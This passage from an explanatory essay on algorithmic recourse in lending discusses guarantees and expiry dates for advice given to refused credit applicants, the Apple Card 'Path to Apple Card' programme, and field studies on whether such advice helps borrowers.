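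Giving applicants an expiry date is honest, but by itself the date only lets them know when to stop relying on the advice. It also rules out slow actions. A borrower who needs six months to raise her credit score can't use advice that expires in 60 days. The date is much more useful when the lender promises to approve anyone who completes the recommended actions by then.

A lender could keep such a promise by storing the old model and approving anyone who meets its terms before the date, whatever the new model predicts. In the scorecard example, the lender would approve the applicant with three cards even though she now has only 44 points. If the deduction for cards rose because they have become a stronger sign of default, the lender takes on some extra risk. That seems fair, because the lender, not the applicant, decides when to change the model, how much advice to give and how long the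 promise lasts.

A guarantee's weakness is that it also covers bad advice, such as telling applicants to open empty accounts. Limiting advice to actions that should make applicants more likely to repay largely solves this, though some will then face harder tasks or lose their only route to approval. For ordinary lending, the best arrangement is probably a guarantee that has an expiry date and covers only such advice.

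A guarantee is harder to give when places are limited. If the lender with three loans had promised one to each of the two refused applicants, it would have to make extra loans or refuse the person on 80, whose score is higher than theirs. It could safely promise a loan to one of them by reserving it, but the person on 70 would still lose their loan. An institution that can't reserve places should tell applicants what score was enough last time and that it may not be enough next time.

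## What is known about people who act on such advice

Almost all the evidence so far about people who follow recourse comes from simulations or from volunteers who imagined being refused. There seems to be no published trial in which a lender gave refused applicants computed recourse and then tracked who reapplied, got the loan and repaid it. The search for such a trial consisted of only three queries to a preprint archive and a few to the web, so one may exist. The search didn't cover credit-score simulators or surveys of what refused applicants do next.

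*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) calls evaluation on real users "still missing", because it is hard to stage a realistic situation in which someone feels unfairly treated by a machine. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) reports no public dataset of real recourse, and adds that even the standard example, recourse for bank loans, doesn't seem to exist outside the literature.

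Six things have to happen for advice to help a refused applicant. The table lists the closest field evidence for each, none of which comes from a test of a recourse algorithm.

| Link | Nearest field evidence |
|---|---|
| She reads the advice | Emails to student borrowers about their credit scores |
| She acts on it | The same emails, and sign-ups for a loan meant to build credit |
| She reapplies | One credit card's programme for refused applicants |
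| The lender approves her | The same programme, and erased bankruptcy records |
| She repays | Erased records in the United States and Chile |
| She is better off | Jobs, earnings, debts and savings in the same studies |

If each of the six steps succeeded for 80% of the people who reached it, only 26% would complete them all. Kenny and colleagues suggest measuring the value of advice in a similar way, by multiplying whether a person follows it by the benefit if she does.

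### A lender that tells people what to do

Since 2020, some applicants who were refused an Apple Card, a US credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, have received something close to loan recourse, so the claim that it doesn't exist outside the literature was too pessimistic. According to MacRumors' *Apple Launches 'Path to Apple Card' Program to Help Declined Applicants* (2020), emails inviting refused applicants to join the programme began on 29 June 2020. The programme could run for four months, with a progress update each month.

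Apple describes the steps as personalised. They can include making every required payment on time, clearing overdue balances and reducing card and personal loan debt to a set target. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (Olckers and Walsh, 2023) quotes one applicant who had to pay off an old card and cut their card debt from over $4,000 to under $670 in four months, a reduction of more than $830 a month.

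Recourse advice is much more specific than an ordinary refusal notice. One standard US reason code is "too many bankcards with high balance compared to credit limit", which doesn't specify how many cards is too many or how high a balance is too high.

People who finish the programme get an invitation to reapply that lasts 14 days. After that, Goldman Sachs may judge them by its standard criteria. Approval isn't certain even within the 14 days, because a drop in income or a rise in monthly payments during the programme can count against them. Apple warns people about these two features, which a flipset alone would leave out, but it doesn't explain how Goldman Sachs chooses the steps.

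Apple (2024) announced that over 200,000 people had got the card after completing their steps. Large numbers of people therefore carry out demanding financial advice, reapply and get approved. But the announcement doesn't give the number who enrolled, so the success rate is unknown. It would be about half if 400,000 people enrolled and about a tenth if 2 million did. The announcement also has no comparison group, and some of the 200,000 would surely have paid down their debts and qualified without the advice.

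The announcement also omits whether they repaid. Goldman Sachs presumably has the card's repayment records and the before-and-after records that Plečko and colleagues had to simulate. These would be more informative than any simulation. Goldman Sachs has since agreed to transfer the card to Chase, which may use different approval criteria.

### Who gets the offer

Goldman Sachs invites people to complete the steps only if it thinks they could then qualify. Olckers and Walsh use a model of a profit-seeking lender to explain why such a lender wouldn't invite everyone. They also find that offering recourse can make some applicants worse off.

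Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender earns $100 on a good borrower and loses $300 on a bad one. Without recourse, it approves anyone with at least a 75% chance of being good, which is where it breaks even. Now suppose it can ask applicants to pay down some debt first. Half of those it asks will do so, whether they are good or bad borrowers, and each one who does is worth $60 more to the lender. Its most profitable policy is then:

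- refuse applicants with less than a 60% chance of being good
- ask those between 60% and 90% to pay down debt first
- approve those at 90% or above straight away.

Applicants between 60% and 75% gain a way to get approved. Those between 75% and 90% would have got the loan immediately, but now have to pay down debt first, and half of them give up. The lender offers nothing to those below 60%. In this model, a lender stops refusing people outright only if the required steps would make up for the whole loss on a bad borrower, or are so demanding that no bad borrower would complete them.

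The model doesn't show that Goldman Sachs raised its standards when the programme began. If the bank did raise them, some of the 200,000 would have got their cards sooner without the programme.

### Reading the advice and acting on it

The best evidence on the first two links comes from *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021), which reports an experiment with 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, a US student-loan company. From June 2015, all of them could see their FICO score, a widely used credit score, on the company's website, along with two reason codes for it. About 90%, chosen at random, got quarterly emails telling them that the score was available, and the rest got none.

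Most people ignored the emails. In the first year, 48% of those who received them opened at least one, and 21% looked at the page, compared with 12% of those who got no emails. (The introduction to the 2019 manuscript gives 32% instead of 21%, which is close to the figure for two years.)

The emails changed behaviour slightly. After a year, 17.5% of the customers without emails had recently been at least 30 days late on a payment, and the emails lowered this by 0.7 percentage points. They also raised the average score by 0.7 points, from 676. The emails led only about 8 in every 100 people to view the page. If the whole effect came from those people, viewing the page cut their rate of late payment by 9 percentage points and raised their scores by 8 points. By the end of the second year, the effect on late payments was no longer statistically significant, though most of the gain in scores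 remained.

The reason codes don't seem to explain all of this. For 30% of customers, the codes listed only things they couldn't act on, such as the length of their credit history, yet the emails reduced late payments in this group too. In a survey of 3,511 customers, nearly everyone already knew which habits are good for a credit score, whether or not they had received emails, but the emails improved their knowledge of their own score. Homonoff and colleagues suggest that some people paid on time because they discovered that their credit was worse than they had thought.

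This result is mildly encouraging for recourse, because a flipset also shows a person how far she is from approval. But the customers in the experiment hadn't just been refused anything, nobody gave them a target, and the experiment didn't follow them to a new application.

The people who responded most had scores between 600 and 638. Their late payments fell by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.4 for everyone else. Customers with scores below 600 showed no similarly large improvement. Two thirds of their overdue accounts were at least 90 days late. Many refused applicants are probably in the same position, which fits Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's worry that the people who most need recourse will be least able to use it.

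Small obstacles can also stop people from acting. In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2023) studied 1,531 members of a St. Louis credit union who had said they were interested in a loan designed to build credit. They let about half, chosen at random, sign up in the ordinary way and told the others to take an online course first. The course took about 50 minutes, far less time than most recourse requires. Staff often waived it and only six people started it, yet 12% of this group took the loan within 18 months, compared with 30% of the other group.

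### When a sensible action backfires

The loan in St. Louis is the sort of cheap action that recourse software might recommend. The credit union sets aside $600, and the member makes 12 monthly payments of about $54 and gets $50 back after each. She gets a record of repaying an instalment loan at a total cost of about $48.

On average, easier access to the loan changed credit scores by −1.9 points, with a standard error of 2.7, which Burke and colleagues call a rather precisely estimated zero. The estimate is precise for the effect of *offering* the loan, but take-up differed by only 18 percentage points between the two groups. Dividing by 0.18 gives the effect on people who took the loan because it was easier to get. The 95% range for that effect runs from a loss of about 40 points to a gain of about 19, which includes both serious harm and a useful benefit.

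Burke and colleagues also found opposite effects within the average when they divided people into thirds by how much instalment borrowing they already had. After six months, access to the loan had raised scores by about 15 points in the third with the least borrowing and lowered them by about 17 in the third with the most. People in the third with the most borrowing fell further behind on their payments, probably mostly on their other loans. The differences were similar after a year, but there was no evidence of them at 18 months.

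About 40% of borrowers who took the new loan were more than 30 days late on a payment at least once, and a late payment stays on a US credit record for seven years.

None of these people were following computed recourse, so the study doesn't show that recourse backfires, but it does show how an action can improve one feature and damage another when both depend on the same budget. Even a causal model would fail to predict this if it left out the applicant's monthly budget. The lender could reduce the risk by checking the applicant's credit file for existing instalment loans.

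Among the people in the study who could take the loan without the course, those who took it improved their scores by 11 points more than those who didn't. Burke and colleagues conclude that people whose credit was already improving were more likely to sign up, though their data can't quite rule out an effect of the loan itself, since 11 points is within the wide range above. People who join Path to Apple Card and pay off thousands of dollars of debt may also have had improving credit already, so the figure of 200,000 Apple Cards may overstate the program's effect.

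### Approval without any change in the person

Because credit bureaus delete old records, researchers can study what happens when an input to the lender's decision improves but the borrower stays the same. US bureaus remove Chapter 13 bankruptcies after seven years and Chapter 7 bankruptcies after ten. In *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) used credit records for about 300,000 people to compare those who had filed each kind of bankruptcy around the seven-year mark.

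| Outcome | Before removal | Change due to removal |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 594 | +9, immediately |
| Total credit card limit | $2,784 | +$1,328 after three years |
| Total credit card balance | $1,819 | +$781 after three years |
| Has a mortgage | 41.0% | +2.0 percentage points after one year |

When credit scores rose by 9 points, card limits rose by nearly half. Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney (2017), in *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals*, found the same pattern of higher scores, limits and balances among 246,000 people whose bankruptcies or written-off debts were removed from their credit reports. So changing one input can open up a lot of credit. But the removals hid the bankruptcy or debt from lenders, whereas lenders can usually still see the rest of a borrower's record after she follows recourse advice.

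People whose bankruptcies had been erased from their credit files had done nothing except wait, and the erased record still helped predict whether they would fall behind on debts. Dobbie and colleagues compared people whose bankruptcy had recently been erased with people who had never gone bankrupt, allowing for their earlier credit scores. The former bankrupts were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card in the next three years, on a base of 19.3%. For mortgages, the gap was 11.1 points on a base of 11.7%.

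This resembles the "defiant" case described by Fokkema and colleagues, in which a person's profile improves but her chance of repaying doesn't. It gives lenders a fair idea of what to expect from people who open empty accounts, but not from people who pay down their debts. It also suggests that a lender who replaced "ever defaulted" with "recently defaulted" would lose some useful information.

### Who pays when lenders can't tell borrowers apart

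In February 2012, a new law made Chile's credit bureaus stop reporting the existing defaults of about 2.8 million people, 21% of adults. The law covered anyone whose defaults totaled less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000). Banks could still see defaults on bank loans, but not those on store cards or utility bills.

Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, used data on every bank borrower in the country. They predicted each person's risk of default with and without the deleted records to find who would look safer to a bank after the deletion and who would look riskier. Borrowing rose by 11.8% among people who looked safer and fell by 6.4% among people who looked riskier. The second group was larger, so the two groups' total borrowing fell by 3.5%.

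The main losers were people with no recorded default who otherwise resembled people with one. Borrowing fell by a larger share among those with lower incomes. Interest rates on small loans rose from about 26% to about 31%.

Comparing defaulters with everyone else would suggest that the deletion raised defaulters' borrowing by 46%, but part of that gap came from other people borrowing less. A trial of recourse could likewise count other applicants' losses as benefits of the advice if it compared people who received it with applicants competing for the same loans.

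The deletion changed many records at once without making anyone a better borrower, so it shows in extreme form what could happen if thousands of applicants gamed a model. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found a milder version after US bureaus purged some public records in 2017. People who lost a record became 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted away from those in parts of the market where these records were common. Neither result suggests that advice would cause harm if it makes people more likely to repay.

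In Chile, the drop in the number of people with a default on file didn't last, either. Credit bureaus went on recording new defaults, and within three years the number had nearly returned to its old level.

### More credit and a better life

People can get a higher score and more credit without becoming better off financially. In the US bankruptcy study, people carried about $59 more card debt for every extra $100 of card limit. Credit records don't show whether that debt paid for, say, a car repair that saved someone's job or things they couldn't afford.

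Dobbie and colleagues also used tax and social security records for 3.5 million people to study employment and earnings. Removing the bankruptcy record had almost no effect on either, and they could rule out a rise of more than 0.4 percentage points in employment or 0.4% in earnings after three years. They cite a Swedish study by Bos, Breza and Liberman that found much larger effects from removing default records, about 3 percentage points for employment and 7% for earnings within a year. They attribute the difference to far fewer people defaulting in Sweden, which makes a default there look much worse to an employer.

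In St. Louis, the credit-building loan didn't raise the average score, but there was some evidence that it increased savings. In the Sallie Mae experiment, scores rose, but Homonoff and colleagues had no data on income or savings, so some people may have protected their scores in ways that left them worse off in other ways. An applicant who pays off $3,330 of debt in four months to get an Apple Card has less debt even if Goldman Sachs refuses her again, but she may have no money left for an emergency.

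A lender could test recourse directly with the randomised comparison described earlier, giving flipsets to half of the people it refuses. If 10% of those without flipsets would win approval within a year, a trial with about 3,800 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12% among those with them. But that would leave only about 380 borrowers without flipsets and 460 with them, too few to detect a modest difference in repayment. The lender would also need to ask people in both groups, including those who never reapplied, about their savings and their other bills.
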